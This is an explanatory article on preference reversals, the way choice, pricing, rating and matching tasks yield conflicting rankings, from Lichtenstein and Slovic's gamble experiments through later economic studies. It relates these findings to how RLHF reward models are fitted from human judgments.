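# Preference reversals across question formats and what they mean for learned rewards

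## Ways of asking what people prefer, and how reward models use the answers

A preference reversal occurs when changing how people are asked systematically changes which of two options they rank higher. Suppose Marta can pick one of two raffle tickets at a school fair. One has a 90% chance of winning $10, and the other has a 10% chance of winning $90. Each pays $9 on average. When the stallholder asks which she wants, she picks the ticket with the likely $10 win. The stallholder then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each ticket if she owned it. She says $7 for the ticket she picked and $12 for the other, so she has put the higher price on the ticket she turned down.

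Psychologists have studied answers like Marta's since the late 1960s, and economists since the late 1970s. The problem now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on people's answers to questions of this kind. A machine that picks raffle tickets for Marta would need one ranking of the two tickets, but she has given two. It would pick the likely win if it used her choice, and the long shot if it used her prices. Neither answer looks like a mistake on its own, so it isn't clear which one the machine should use.

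### Four ways of asking

An elicitation procedure, or question format, is a method of getting someone to express a preference. In choice, the person selects one of two or more options, as Marta did when she took the ticket with a likely $10 prize. A choice reveals only the order of someone's preferences, so Marta's doesn't show whether she strongly preferred that ticket or was nearly indifferent.

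In pricing, people put a sum of money on each option, usually one option at a time. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), a review of the research on reversals, uses gambles to illustrate two kinds of price. A buying price is the most someone would pay to play a gamble, and a selling price is the least they would accept for a ticket to play it. Marta's $7 and $12 are selling prices. Her buying prices might well be lower, since people often demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it (economists call this the endowment effect). Selling prices are easier to compare with choices, because Marta imagines that she already holds the ticket and names the sum that would be exactly as good as keeping it. For this reason, economists also call the selling price a "cash equivalent". A buyer, by contrast, starts without the ticket and gives up her own money to get it.

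In a rating task, people score each option on a scale, such as attractiveness from 0 to 10. Marta might give the likely win an 8 and the long shot a 5. She never has to compare the tickets, but we can rank them by her scores.

In matching, the questioner leaves one attribute of an option blank, and the person fills it in so that two options are equally good. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic give the example of a person who must say how probable a $750 prize would have to be to equal a 10% chance of $2,500. The questioner could ask Marta how large the long-shot prize would have to be for that ticket to equal 9 chances in 10 of $10. If she says $150, the questioner infers that she prefers the likely win, because the actual long-shot prize is only $90. If she says $60, the questioner infers that she prefers the long shot, because $90 is more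 than enough. Pricing is a special case of matching, as Slovic notes, because the seller adjusts a sum of money until it is as good as the ticket.

### Procedure invariance and description invariance

Standard theories of rational choice hold that all equivalent ways of asking what someone prefers yield the same order of preference, a principle called procedure invariance. Tversky and colleagues compare it to weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each separately on a scale, and both methods should give the same answer. Choice resembles the pan balance, while pricing, rating and matching resemble the scale.

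For prices, the principle has an exact form, which Slovic takes from Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). Let B be a bet, X a sum of money and C(B) the price that a person states for the bet. Write ≻ for a strict preference and ~ for indifference. Then procedure invariance requires that

B ≻ X if and only if C(B) > X, and B ~ X if and only if C(B) = X.

If Marta prices the likely-win ticket at $7, she should keep it when offered $6, sell it when offered $8, and not care either way at exactly $7.

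Her choice conflicts with her prices. We can show this with any sum between the two prices, such as $9. She priced the long shot at $12, so by procedure invariance she prefers the long shot to $9. She priced the likely win at $7, so she prefers $9 to the likely win. If her preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), she must prefer the long shot to the likely win. But she chose the likely win. Either her preferences are not transitive or procedure invariance has failed, and possibly both. We can't tell which from her choice and two prices alone.

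One person's inconsistent answers don't prove much either, because people answer with some error, and error can affect a choice and a price differently. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models responses to both tasks and points out that, even if everyone's preferences are stable, the share of people who choose the safer option need not equal the share who price it higher. A gap between those shares is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case against procedure invariance has to rest on patterns that random error would not produce.

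Description invariance is a separate principle, though the two are easily confused. It requires that a preference not depend on how someone describes the options. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), count two descriptions as equivalent if the person deciding would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. For example, a doctor can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people live through an operation, or that 10 of 100 die. If the patient's decision depends on which the doctor says, description invariance has failed, and psychologists call the result a framing effect.

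Marta's reversal at the raffle stall is a procedure effect, because the stallholder described the tickets in the same words both times and changed only the form of the answer. It would have been a framing effect if her choice had changed when the stallholder stopped describing 9 chances in 10 of winning and instead described 1 chance in 10 of going home with nothing. Tversky and Kahneman observe that description invariance would hold if people translated every version of a problem into one standard form. Questionnaire designers can approximate this by giving everyone the same wording, but they have no comparable way to avoid procedure effects, since every question has to ask for some form of answer.

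Slovic writes that unless the two principles hold, nobody can represent a person's preferences as the maximization of a utility, a single number attached to each option. Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions behind expected utility theory by how compelling they are, and put invariance first, as the one that all theorists accept. Some theorists had already given up transitivity to fit the way people actually choose, but they kept invariance.

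### From judgments to a reward model

A reward function is machine learning's counterpart to utility. It assigns a score to behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains a system to earn high scores. The scoring rule may be obvious for a game, but no one knows how to write one down for a helpful answer or a considerate household robot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the rule from people instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a human defining the objective and refining it during training, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes it in advance. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control.

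For a language model, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer collects judgments. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators or ordinary users indicate which is better, or how good each one is.
2. The developer fits a reward model to the judgments. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts it until its numbers agree with the recorded judgments as closely as possible.
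3. The developer uses the scores, either to train the language model towards answers that score highly or to pick the best-scoring answer out of many.

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same judgments. A reward model is useful because it can score any number of answers that no person has read, but any effect the question format had on the original judgments can carry over to all of those scores.

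Preference questions come in several formats. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on these methods, shows a pair of answers with a button for a tie, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, and a choice among several generated images. Anthropic's early research on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, with each end meaning that one of the two answers was far better. The scale had no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer. Pricing is less common. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which argues for feedback that records strength of preference, labelers ranked AI answers and entered what they would pay to move from the worse answer to the better. They did not actually pay, so these were only stated buying prices.

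Most of this variety disappears before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs in which one answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". This format records which answer an eight-point judgment favored but discards how strongly. Ratings can also be converted into pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely known dataset, pairs highly rated answers with low-rated ones, which then enter training as though someone had compared the two and picked one. If procedure invariance holds, that conversion loses only detail.

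### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from chosen and rejected answers to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

P(A ≻ B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

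The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. With equal scores it would be 50%, and with a difference of 2 about 88%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, cautions against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

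Fitting uses the formula in reverse to estimate scores from recorded judgments. The penalty for each judgment is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With the scores above, a judgment for A adds 0.31 to the total penalty, and a judgment for B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this total. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is about 1.

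The score r takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not the question format. Suppose 100 raffle visitors answer much as Marta does (the figures are invented). If 73 of them choose the likely win over the long shot, the fitted score of the likely win is about 1 higher. If the scores are instead fitted to the same visitors' selling prices, with the higher-priced ticket counted as preferred, and 73 visitors put the higher price on the long shot, the long shot's score is about 1 higher. Each set of scores reproduces its own data perfectly, and nothing in either fit shows that the other format reverses the ranking.

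Bradley and Terry's formula assumes nothing about prices or ratings so long as the data consist of choices alone. Developers can introduce the assumption that format is irrelevant when they use the formula, and one way they do so is by pooling data from different formats. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) explicitly gives each item a single utility, which generates both the thumbs-up ratings and the pairwise comparisons. Pooling has practical benefits, since ratings can be cheaper to collect and comparisons can be better at ordering the leading candidates. But using one underlying utility for both formats assumes procedure invariance, apart from random error.

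Developers also make this assumption when they treat scores from a single format as a measure of what people want and train a system to raise them. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that this approach assumes that each person has a preference about the answer in front of them, that the annotation task validly captures it, and that combining many people's judgments recovers the true signal. They consider this a reasonable approximation when annotators agree on what they are evaluating, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. The assumption is less reliable when people encounter a question for the first time and form a preference while answering it.

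### Where human judgments still enter training in 2026

Much of the training done in 2026 doesn't require anyone's opinion. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run the tests on a piece of code, and the result serves as the reward. Developers can also build preference pairs this way. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase, and a few lines of code determine which of two answers complied. AI models supply some of the remaining labels.

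Human preference data are still used where there is no right answer to check, such as which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. They also play a large role in evaluation. Arena runs a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models. Its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses. Automatic checking has taken over many of the questions on which the format of a human judgment would matter least. The questions left to people include matters of taste and value, and Ghafouri and colleagues think it is least safe to assume a stable preference behind the answer when questions are value-laden and unfamiliar.

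## Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Marta's answers at the raffle stall fit a pattern that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted before testing for it. In 1968 they had noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices they put on gambles depended mostly on the amounts at stake. If so, the right pair of gambles should lead people to contradict themselves. One would be a P bet (P for probability), a likely win of a modest sum. The other would be a $ bet, an unlikely win of a large sum, with about the same expected value. People would tend to choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

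### The first experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tried this in three experiments. One of their pairs looked like this:

| | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 0.99 to win $4 | 0.01 to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 0.33 to win $16 | 0.67 to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked a bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. No money changed hands. The students chose the P bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73%) put the higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Of all the answers, 42.5% were reversals of this predicted kind, now usually called standard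 reversals. Another 3.1% were of the opposite kind, in which a student chose the $ bet but priced the P bet higher, and 144 students never made one.

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. The students rated the strength of their preferences on a four-step scale from "slight" to "very strong", and when they chose a P bet, their ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they stayed consistent. The reversals seem to come from how the students priced the bets. On average, they priced P bets 7 cents below expected value and $ bets $3.56 above it.

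In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices. The overpricing of $ bets disappeared, and standard reversals fell to 27% of answers while opposite reversals rose to 13%. Even so, 46 of the 66 students whose answers they analyzed had a higher rate of standard reversals than of opposite ones. Selling prices had produced more standard reversals, which is odd under expected utility theory. The theory can allow some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what the buyer ends up with, but it allows none with selling prices.

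The second experiment also used 49 pairs of bets that varied in their wins and losses. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The ratio between the two prizes affected which bet they priced higher, but the size of the losses did not. That ratio had no effect on their choices.

In the third experiment, fourteen students played the bets for real on a roulette wheel. They made each choice three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. To get honest prices, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had devised in 1964, now known as BDM. The seller names a price, and the experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the seller receives the offer; otherwise,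 she keeps the bet and plays it. Suppose a ticket is worth exactly $7 to Marta. If she asks $12 and the offer is $10, she keeps a $7 ticket when she could have had $10. If she asks $5 and the offer is $6, she sells a $7 ticket for $6. Asking $7 avoids both mistakes. Under these conditions, six of the fourteen students reversed at every opportunity and five more did so sometimes.

### Could careless answers produce the pattern?

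People who answer carelessly will contradict themselves now and then, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone would produce. Suppose that a fraction p of people truly prefer the P bet, and that people give the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and with probability s when pricing. The share of standard reversals should then be

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

This adds the people who prefer the P bet, choose correctly and price wrongly to the people who prefer the $ bet, choose wrongly and price correctly. The share of opposite reversals should be

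pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

The data from the first experiment give p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore set p at one half, which brings p(1 − p) as close as possible to 0.295. The two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, but they plainly weren't in any of the three experiments.

In *Preference Reversal*, a review of this research, Braga (2003) objects that they had tested only a special case of the model. The objection has some merit. If nine in ten people truly preferred the $ bet and priced it accordingly, but chose more or less at random, the model would predict about 44% standard reversals and 6% of the opposite kind, close to the students' actual rates. But it is hard to believe that the students chose at random. About two thirds of them never described a preference as "slight", and later experiments,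 in which people faced the same choice many times, rule this out more firmly.

### A casino, and two sceptical economists

Students playing for small sums might not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports that a professional dealer ran the game and volunteers bought chips with their own money. The 44 people who finished the game, which took one to four hours, included seven casino dealers, and the largest loss was $82.75. Players chose the P bet in 229 of the pairs analyzed, and in 185 of those (81%) they priced the $ bet higher. When they had chosen the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 10% of the time.

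The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. One pair set a 7 in 12 chance of losing 17 chips (otherwise winning 7) against a 2 in 12 chance of losing 97 (otherwise winning 11). A player's price for these bets was usually what he would pay to avoid playing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected the large loss to dominate these prices, so that people would sometimes choose the $ bet yet pay more to avoid it. Players did this in 76% of the cases in which they had chosen the $ bet, while the opposite reversal occurred in 20% of the remaining cases. These results are a little less reliable than those for the good bets because about a third of the pairs had to be left out, mostly where a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. They are still useful because a habit of asking too much when selling, or of setting high prices to keep playing, would produce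 reversals on good bets but work against the predicted reversals on bad ones.

Economists were not convinced, and David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They published the results in 1979 as *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real money. To keep people's winnings from changing their appetite for risk, they drew one decision at random at the end and paid only for that. They also suspected that the word "selling" might trigger a habit of haggling, so they asked some people instead for the exact sum that would be as good as the bet. None of these changes eliminated the reversals.

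Grether and Plott concluded that incentives had made the effect stronger, but that depends on how one counts. Braga recalculated their results, leaving out ties:

| | Flat payment | Real stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 49% | 36% |
| Standard reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | 59% | 73% |
| Standard reversals, as a share of all choices | 29% | 26% |
| Opposite reversals, as a share of all choices | 6% | 8% |

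With real stakes, fewer people chose the P bet, but those who did were more likely to reverse. Standard reversals became slightly less common as a share of all choices. Incentives probably made little difference.

Braga reviews experiments in which other economists raised the stakes or made them more vivid. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel had players compete for shares of 2,000 Swiss francs, and standard reversals fell to 45% of P-bet choices, from 67% for the same bets in Grether and Plott's experiment. Reilly put people's cash on the desk in front of them and told some of them the expected value of each bet; reversals became less frequent but stayed common. Harrison argued in 1994 that none of these experiments gave people much reason to be careful, because an inconsistent answer cost them less than a cent on average. Braga replies that Harrison could calculate only the smallest possible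 cost, since nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. When Harrison made the P bet worth a dollar more than the $ bet, reversals of both kinds dropped from 45% to 10% of choices. A dollar was at least a quarter of the $ bet's expected value, and people who find one bet clearly better will both choose it and price it higher, so the drop isn't surprising.

### Finding the cause with a sure sum

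Grether and Plott had shown that the effect was real, but not which assumption of the theory was wrong. As with Marta's answers, a reversal could mean that people's preferences are intransitive, that procedure invariance has failed, or both.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities in their 1990 paper by adding a sure sum of money, X, and asking people to choose between X and each bet. They then looked at the reversals in which X happened to fall between the two prices. Marta priced the long shot at $12 and the likely win at $7, so $9 would do for her. She has already chosen the likely win over the long shot, and her two further choices can come out in four ways:

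| Long shot or $9? | Likely win or $9? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $9 | Her choices agree with her prices but run in a circle, so they are intransitive |
| $9 | $9 | She overpriced the long shot: she asked $12 for it but gives it up for $9 |
| Long shot | Likely win | She underpriced the likely win: she asked $7 for it but won't take $9 |
| $9 | Likely win | She overpriced the long shot and underpriced the likely win |

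Except in the top row, Marta's three choices fit a single ranking, and only her prices disagree with it.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested 18 such sets of options, covering a wide range of odds and prizes. People chose the P bet in 74% of cases but priced it higher in only 34%. Standard reversals made up 45% of the answers and the opposite kind 4%. *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, a later chapter by Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, attributes less than 10% of the reversals to intransitive choices and less than 10% to underpricing the P bet alone. In the remaining reversals, more than 80% of the total, people overpriced the $ bet, and in some of these they also underpriced the P bet.

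The experiment also dealt with an objection to the BDM procedure. Under BDM, stating a bet's true value is the best strategy only for people who satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a preference between two gambles survive when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Many people violate it. Someone with transitive preferences might therefore have good reason to state a price other than the bet's value to her, and the payment scheme would cause the reversal. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by using only the order of the stated prices. They drew a pair of bets at random and gave the participant an even chance of playing the one she had chosen or the one she had priced higher. The reversals still occurred under this scheme.

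Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out a drawback of this solution. If only the order of the prices counts, people have little reason to get the amounts right, which makes it risky to call a price too high or too low. A preset X can also miss some intransitive people. If a woman's choices run in a circle only for sums between $8 and $8.50, a question about $9 won't reveal it. The diagnosis needed a test that rewarded accurate pricing and used many different sums, which Loomes and Pogrebna later supplied.

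### Why people overprice the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation is based on how people set prices. A person asked what the $ bet above is worth has to answer in dollars, so she starts with the most obvious dollar figure, the $16 prize, and lowers it to account for the risk of losing. This is called anchoring and adjustment, and people generally adjust too little, partly because it is hard to convert a probability into dollars. That hardly matters for the P bet, where the right adjustment is only from $4 to $3.95, but her price for the $ bet should drop from $16 to about $4, and it stays well above that. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One student in the third experiment defended his price for a $ bet by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted that he had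 looked at the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

Scale compatibility is a more general version of the idea. People give more weight to an attribute when it comes in the same units as their answer, whether or not they use it as an anchor. Slovic and colleagues first tested this on predictions, which don't depend on taste. They gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve large companies: its market value in dollars one year and its rank by profit the next. Half of the students predicted the company's new market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value. The dollar figure carried 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and 32% in the rank predictions. In another study, students predicted which of two classmates would do better in a history course. Those asked who would get the higher grade picked the classmate with the better earlier grade 56% of the time,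 compared with 49% for those asked who would get the higher class rank. Anchoring can't easily explain this small difference, because the students didn't have to produce a number and so had nothing to adjust.

For gambles, compatibility means that prizes should weigh more in pricing than in choice. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman put this into a formula. Take one bet with probability p of winning x and another with probability q of winning y. A person chooses the first if

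log p + α log x > log q + α log y,

and gives it the higher price if the same inequality holds with β in place of α. The two numbers are the weights on money in choosing and in pricing, and compatibility implies that β is larger than α. It was for 87% of their 179 subjects.

Marta's tickets show how this produces a reversal. The likely win is nine times as probable as the long shot, and its prize is a ninth as large, so the two tie when the weight on money is exactly 1. Anyone with a weight below 1 in choosing and above 1 in pricing will reverse. If the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, the formula gives the long shot a value of about $5.10 in choosing and $13.20 in pricing, while the likely win is worth about $8.80 in choosing and $9.20 in pricing. The same change in weight more than doubles the value of the long shot and barely changes that of the likely win, which is the imbalance found in the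 1990 diagnosis.

If matching units are the cause, reversals should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and colleagues replaced the cash with prizes such as cinema passes, a weekend at the coast or a trip to Hawaii. People chose the P bet about as often as before, but standard reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Some reversals remained, perhaps because people can still put a rough dollar value on these prizes.

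Reversals should also occur without gambles, as long as the options contain sums of money. Slovic and colleagues offered 169 students payments of different sizes at different dates, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In the pricing task, students named the smallest immediate payment they would accept instead. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. In 52% of the answers, students chose the earlier payment but priced the later one higher, while the opposite reversal made up 3%.

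People also price options one at a time but choose between them side by side. To test whether this difference caused the reversals, Slovic and colleagues had a new group rate the attractiveness of each payment from 0 to 20, which people also do one option at a time, but not in dollars. The ratings favored the earlier payment in 76% of cases, almost the same share as the choices, and only 11% of answers reversed. For these payments, at least, the unit of the answer mattered much more than seeing the options separately.

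Compatibility can also make two matching tasks give different results. When Slovic and colleagues had people fill in a missing number, the answers implied a preference for the P bet in 73% of cases if the number was a probability, but in about half if it was a prize. If compatibility were the only cause, the rate in direct choice would fall between these two, but people chose the P bet 76% of the time. To explain the extra preference for the safer bet in choice, Slovic and colleagues suggested the prominence effect, the tendency of the most important attribute to count for more in choice than in matching.

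### Regret and random choice

Regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, offers a different explanation. It assumes that people's prices accurately reflect their choices, but it allows those choices to be intransitive. According to the theory, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option, and they give large differences disproportionate weight. Marta takes the long shot over $9 because she might miss $90 if she took the $9. She takes $9 over the likely win because the likely win would gain her one extra dollar or lose her nine. The theory still allows her to choose the likely win over the long shot when she compares them directly, which would make her choices circular.

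Such circles occur. Loomes and other researchers found in 1991 that they went in the direction regret theory predicts more often than in the opposite direction, though most people's choices weren't circular. Other economists replied that random error could produce the same imbalance, and Loomes and Pogrebna show how. Suppose 100 people have transitive underlying preferences, but their choices vary from one occasion to the next. Each chooses the P bet over the $ bet half the time. When each bet is offered against the same sure sum, they choose the $ bet 27% of the time and the P bet 7% of the time, because their valuations of the $ bet vary more. The chance of a circle in the direction of the usual reversal is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6%. A researcher who asked each person once would count about 13 circles one way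 and 3 the other, and would probably mistake the difference for evidence of intransitive preferences.

The remedy is to ask the same question many times. Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people choose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. Participants also chose repeatedly between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, which let Loomes and Pogrebna estimate the sum at which each person switched. They then had participants value each bet directly four times, by moving a slider, under BDM incentives. To help people answer consistently, Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any mention of buying or selling and mixed the valuations in with the choices.

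Twelve people showed the standard reversal when their values were inferred from choices, compared with 117 when they stated their values directly. One person showed the opposite reversal in each case. Of those 117, 102 had chosen the P bet all eight times, so they were hardly choosing at random. 85 of them had valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most the P bet could pay. Regret theory can't account for that. The result is more convincing because Loomes was one of the theory's originators.

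It also supports the 1990 diagnosis, with the correction that people slightly overpriced the P bet as well. On average, people stated a value of £18.32 for the $ bet, while their choices implied £6.55. For the P bet, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18. Loomes and Pogrebna add that "overpriced" here means only priced higher than the choices imply, and that they don't regard choices as the true preferences.

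People were also consistent within the valuation task. Those who put a high value on one $ bet also put a high value on another (rank correlation 0.92), but the values they stated for a $ bet were only weakly related to the values their choices implied (0.17). For anyone collecting such answers to train a reward model, asking more people, or asking the same people again, would make each ranking more precise but would not make the two rankings agree.

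Random error still explains part of what researchers observe. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that people who are unsure of their own valuations have more room to overprice a $ bet. Asking more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4 would be silly, but asking $9 for a bet that might pay $16 doesn't look absurd. If they are right, the pattern should change when people answer with a probability instead of a price.

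Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested this with 60 people, using a mirror image of BDM. Each person started with a sum of cash and named the chance of winning a prize that would make her willing to give up the cash. Standard reversals fell from 45% with prices to 17% with probabilities, while the opposite kind rose from 3% to 10%. Collins and James then fitted a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which people have ordinary expected-utility preferences but choose with some randomness. For the probability answers it predicted 23% and 10%, fairly close to the observed 17% and 10%. For the prices it predicted about 20% of each kind, far from the observed 45% and 3%. Random choice can account for most of the reversals that remain when people answer in probabilities, but the large excess of standard reversals appears only when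 they answer in money.

Recent experiments still find that excess. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (2021), an eye-tracking study, notes that people who choose the P bet often price the $ bet higher more than half the time.

### Repetition, markets and arbitrage

Practice reduces reversals somewhat. In an early experiment by Harold Lindman, people's prices were more consistent with their choices by the sixth round. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel ran their experiment twice and played out one decision for real in between. By Braga's count, standard reversals fell from 32.5% to 18.2% of all choices. As a share of P-bet choices, the drop was much smaller, from 54% to 47.5%, and Pommerehne and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets being played before they answered.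 This lowered the rate of standard reversals, though they still outnumbered the opposite kind.

Markets reduce reversals more. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) reports that reversals became less frequent when people set prices by trading with one another instead of answering a question alone. In sealed-bid auctions with several rounds, opening prices show the usual pattern, but by the end the reversals are smaller in dollar terms. Some experiments with repetition and feedback have found the two kinds of reversal about equally common, which is roughly what random error would produce. A trader who pays too much for a long shot finds out quickly, while someone who names a price on a questionnaire usually gets no feedback on it.

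The most direct pressure to correct a reversal comes from arbitrage, in which someone profits from another person's inconsistent prices. Suppose Marta, who valued the long shot at $12, would also pay that much for it. The stallholder sells it to her for $12. He then offers to swap it for the likely win, and she agrees because she prefers the likely win. Finally, he buys the likely win back for $7, the price she named. He now has both tickets again and $5 of her money, and he can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

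Lichtenstein and Slovic explained a money pump of this kind to students in their third experiment. They interviewed the eleven who had reversed and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood how the pump worked. The other two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. The interviews suggest that most people dislike being inconsistent once they see what it could cost them, though eleven students talking to an insistent experimenter are not strong evidence about people in general.

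People can become more consistent without reasoning better. When Collins and James asked for probabilities, people reversed their preferences less often but were more likely to make plain mistakes, such as giving a better value to a bet that was worse in every respect. Marta also can't tell from a money pump which of her answers to correct. She could stop the stallholder from taking her money either by lowering her price for the long shot or by keeping that price and choosing the long shot.

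## Why the most important attribute counts for more in choices

Scale compatibility explains why Marta priced the long shot so high, but not why people choosing between two such tickets favor the likely win so strongly. The prominence effect, in which the most important, or prominent, attribute counts for more in choice than in matching, may explain this if that attribute is the chance of winning. Slovic noticed the effect in 1975, when he asked people to match pairs of options by adjusting them until both were equally good, and later had them choose one from each pair. Most took the option that was better on the more important attribute, though people who consider two options equal might be expected to split about evenly.

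Probability seems to be an important attribute that counts for more in choosing than in matching. Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, had 32 students compare medical treatments that differed in their benefit, either effectiveness or pain relief, and in the probability of achieving it. The students treated probability as the more important attribute when matching and gave it still more weight when choosing.

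### Lives against dollars

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's 1988 paper contains the best-known example. About 600 people die each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and the ministry of transport is considering two programs:

| | Expected deaths per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program X | 500 | $55 million |
| Program Y | 570 | $12 million |

Of the people who chose between the programs, 67% took X, the safer one. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing, such as the cost of X, and filled in the value that would make the two programs equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million implied that she preferred Y, because X actually cost $55 million. Only 4% of these answers favored X.

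Program X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life. Two thirds of the people who chose between the programs accepted that price, while nearly everyone who did the matching task rejected it. Careless choosing could not produce this gap, because it would move the share choosing X towards one half but not past it.

The same shift appeared when the options were job applicants or benefit plans. Participants favored an engineer with more technical knowledge over one who was good with people more often when choosing than when matching. The same was true for a plan that paid more after one year, compared with one that paid more after four.

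### A trade-off that depends on the task

To describe these results, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed the contingent weighting model. Let F(A) be the value a person sees in option A on the more important attribute, and G(A) the value she sees in it on the other one. In task t, which may be choice or matching, she prefers A to B if

α_t F(A) + β_t G(A) > α_t F(B) + β_t G(B).

F and G stay the same in every task, so she sees the same facts and likes the same things about them. Only the weights α and β change. The prominence effect means α/β is larger in choice than in matching.

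For the road programs, suppose F counts lives saved and G counts millions of dollars saved. Then α/β is how many millions of dollars a person would spend to save one life, and she prefers X if that number is above 43/70, or about 0.614. If she would spend $900,000 per life when choosing and $400,000 when matching, she will choose X. When asked to match, she will set X's cost at $40 million, which is Y's $12 million plus $400,000 for each of the 70 extra lives X saves.

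Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later used a formula with the same structure for gambles, giving money more weight in pricing than in choice. Neither formula explains why the weights change. Whatever the cause, the change is a problem for a reward model, because a single score for each program implies a single exchange rate between lives and dollars.

### Why the weights might change

Slovic's explanation was that people look for a reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is easy to think of and defend. Taken to the extreme, this becomes a lexicographic rule, where people compare the options on the most important attribute and look at the next one only to break a tie. Few people can be following the rule strictly, since a third of the choosers took the cheaper program. But choosers can lean towards it, whereas people who match can't use it at all, because they have to produce a number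 that balances one difference against another.

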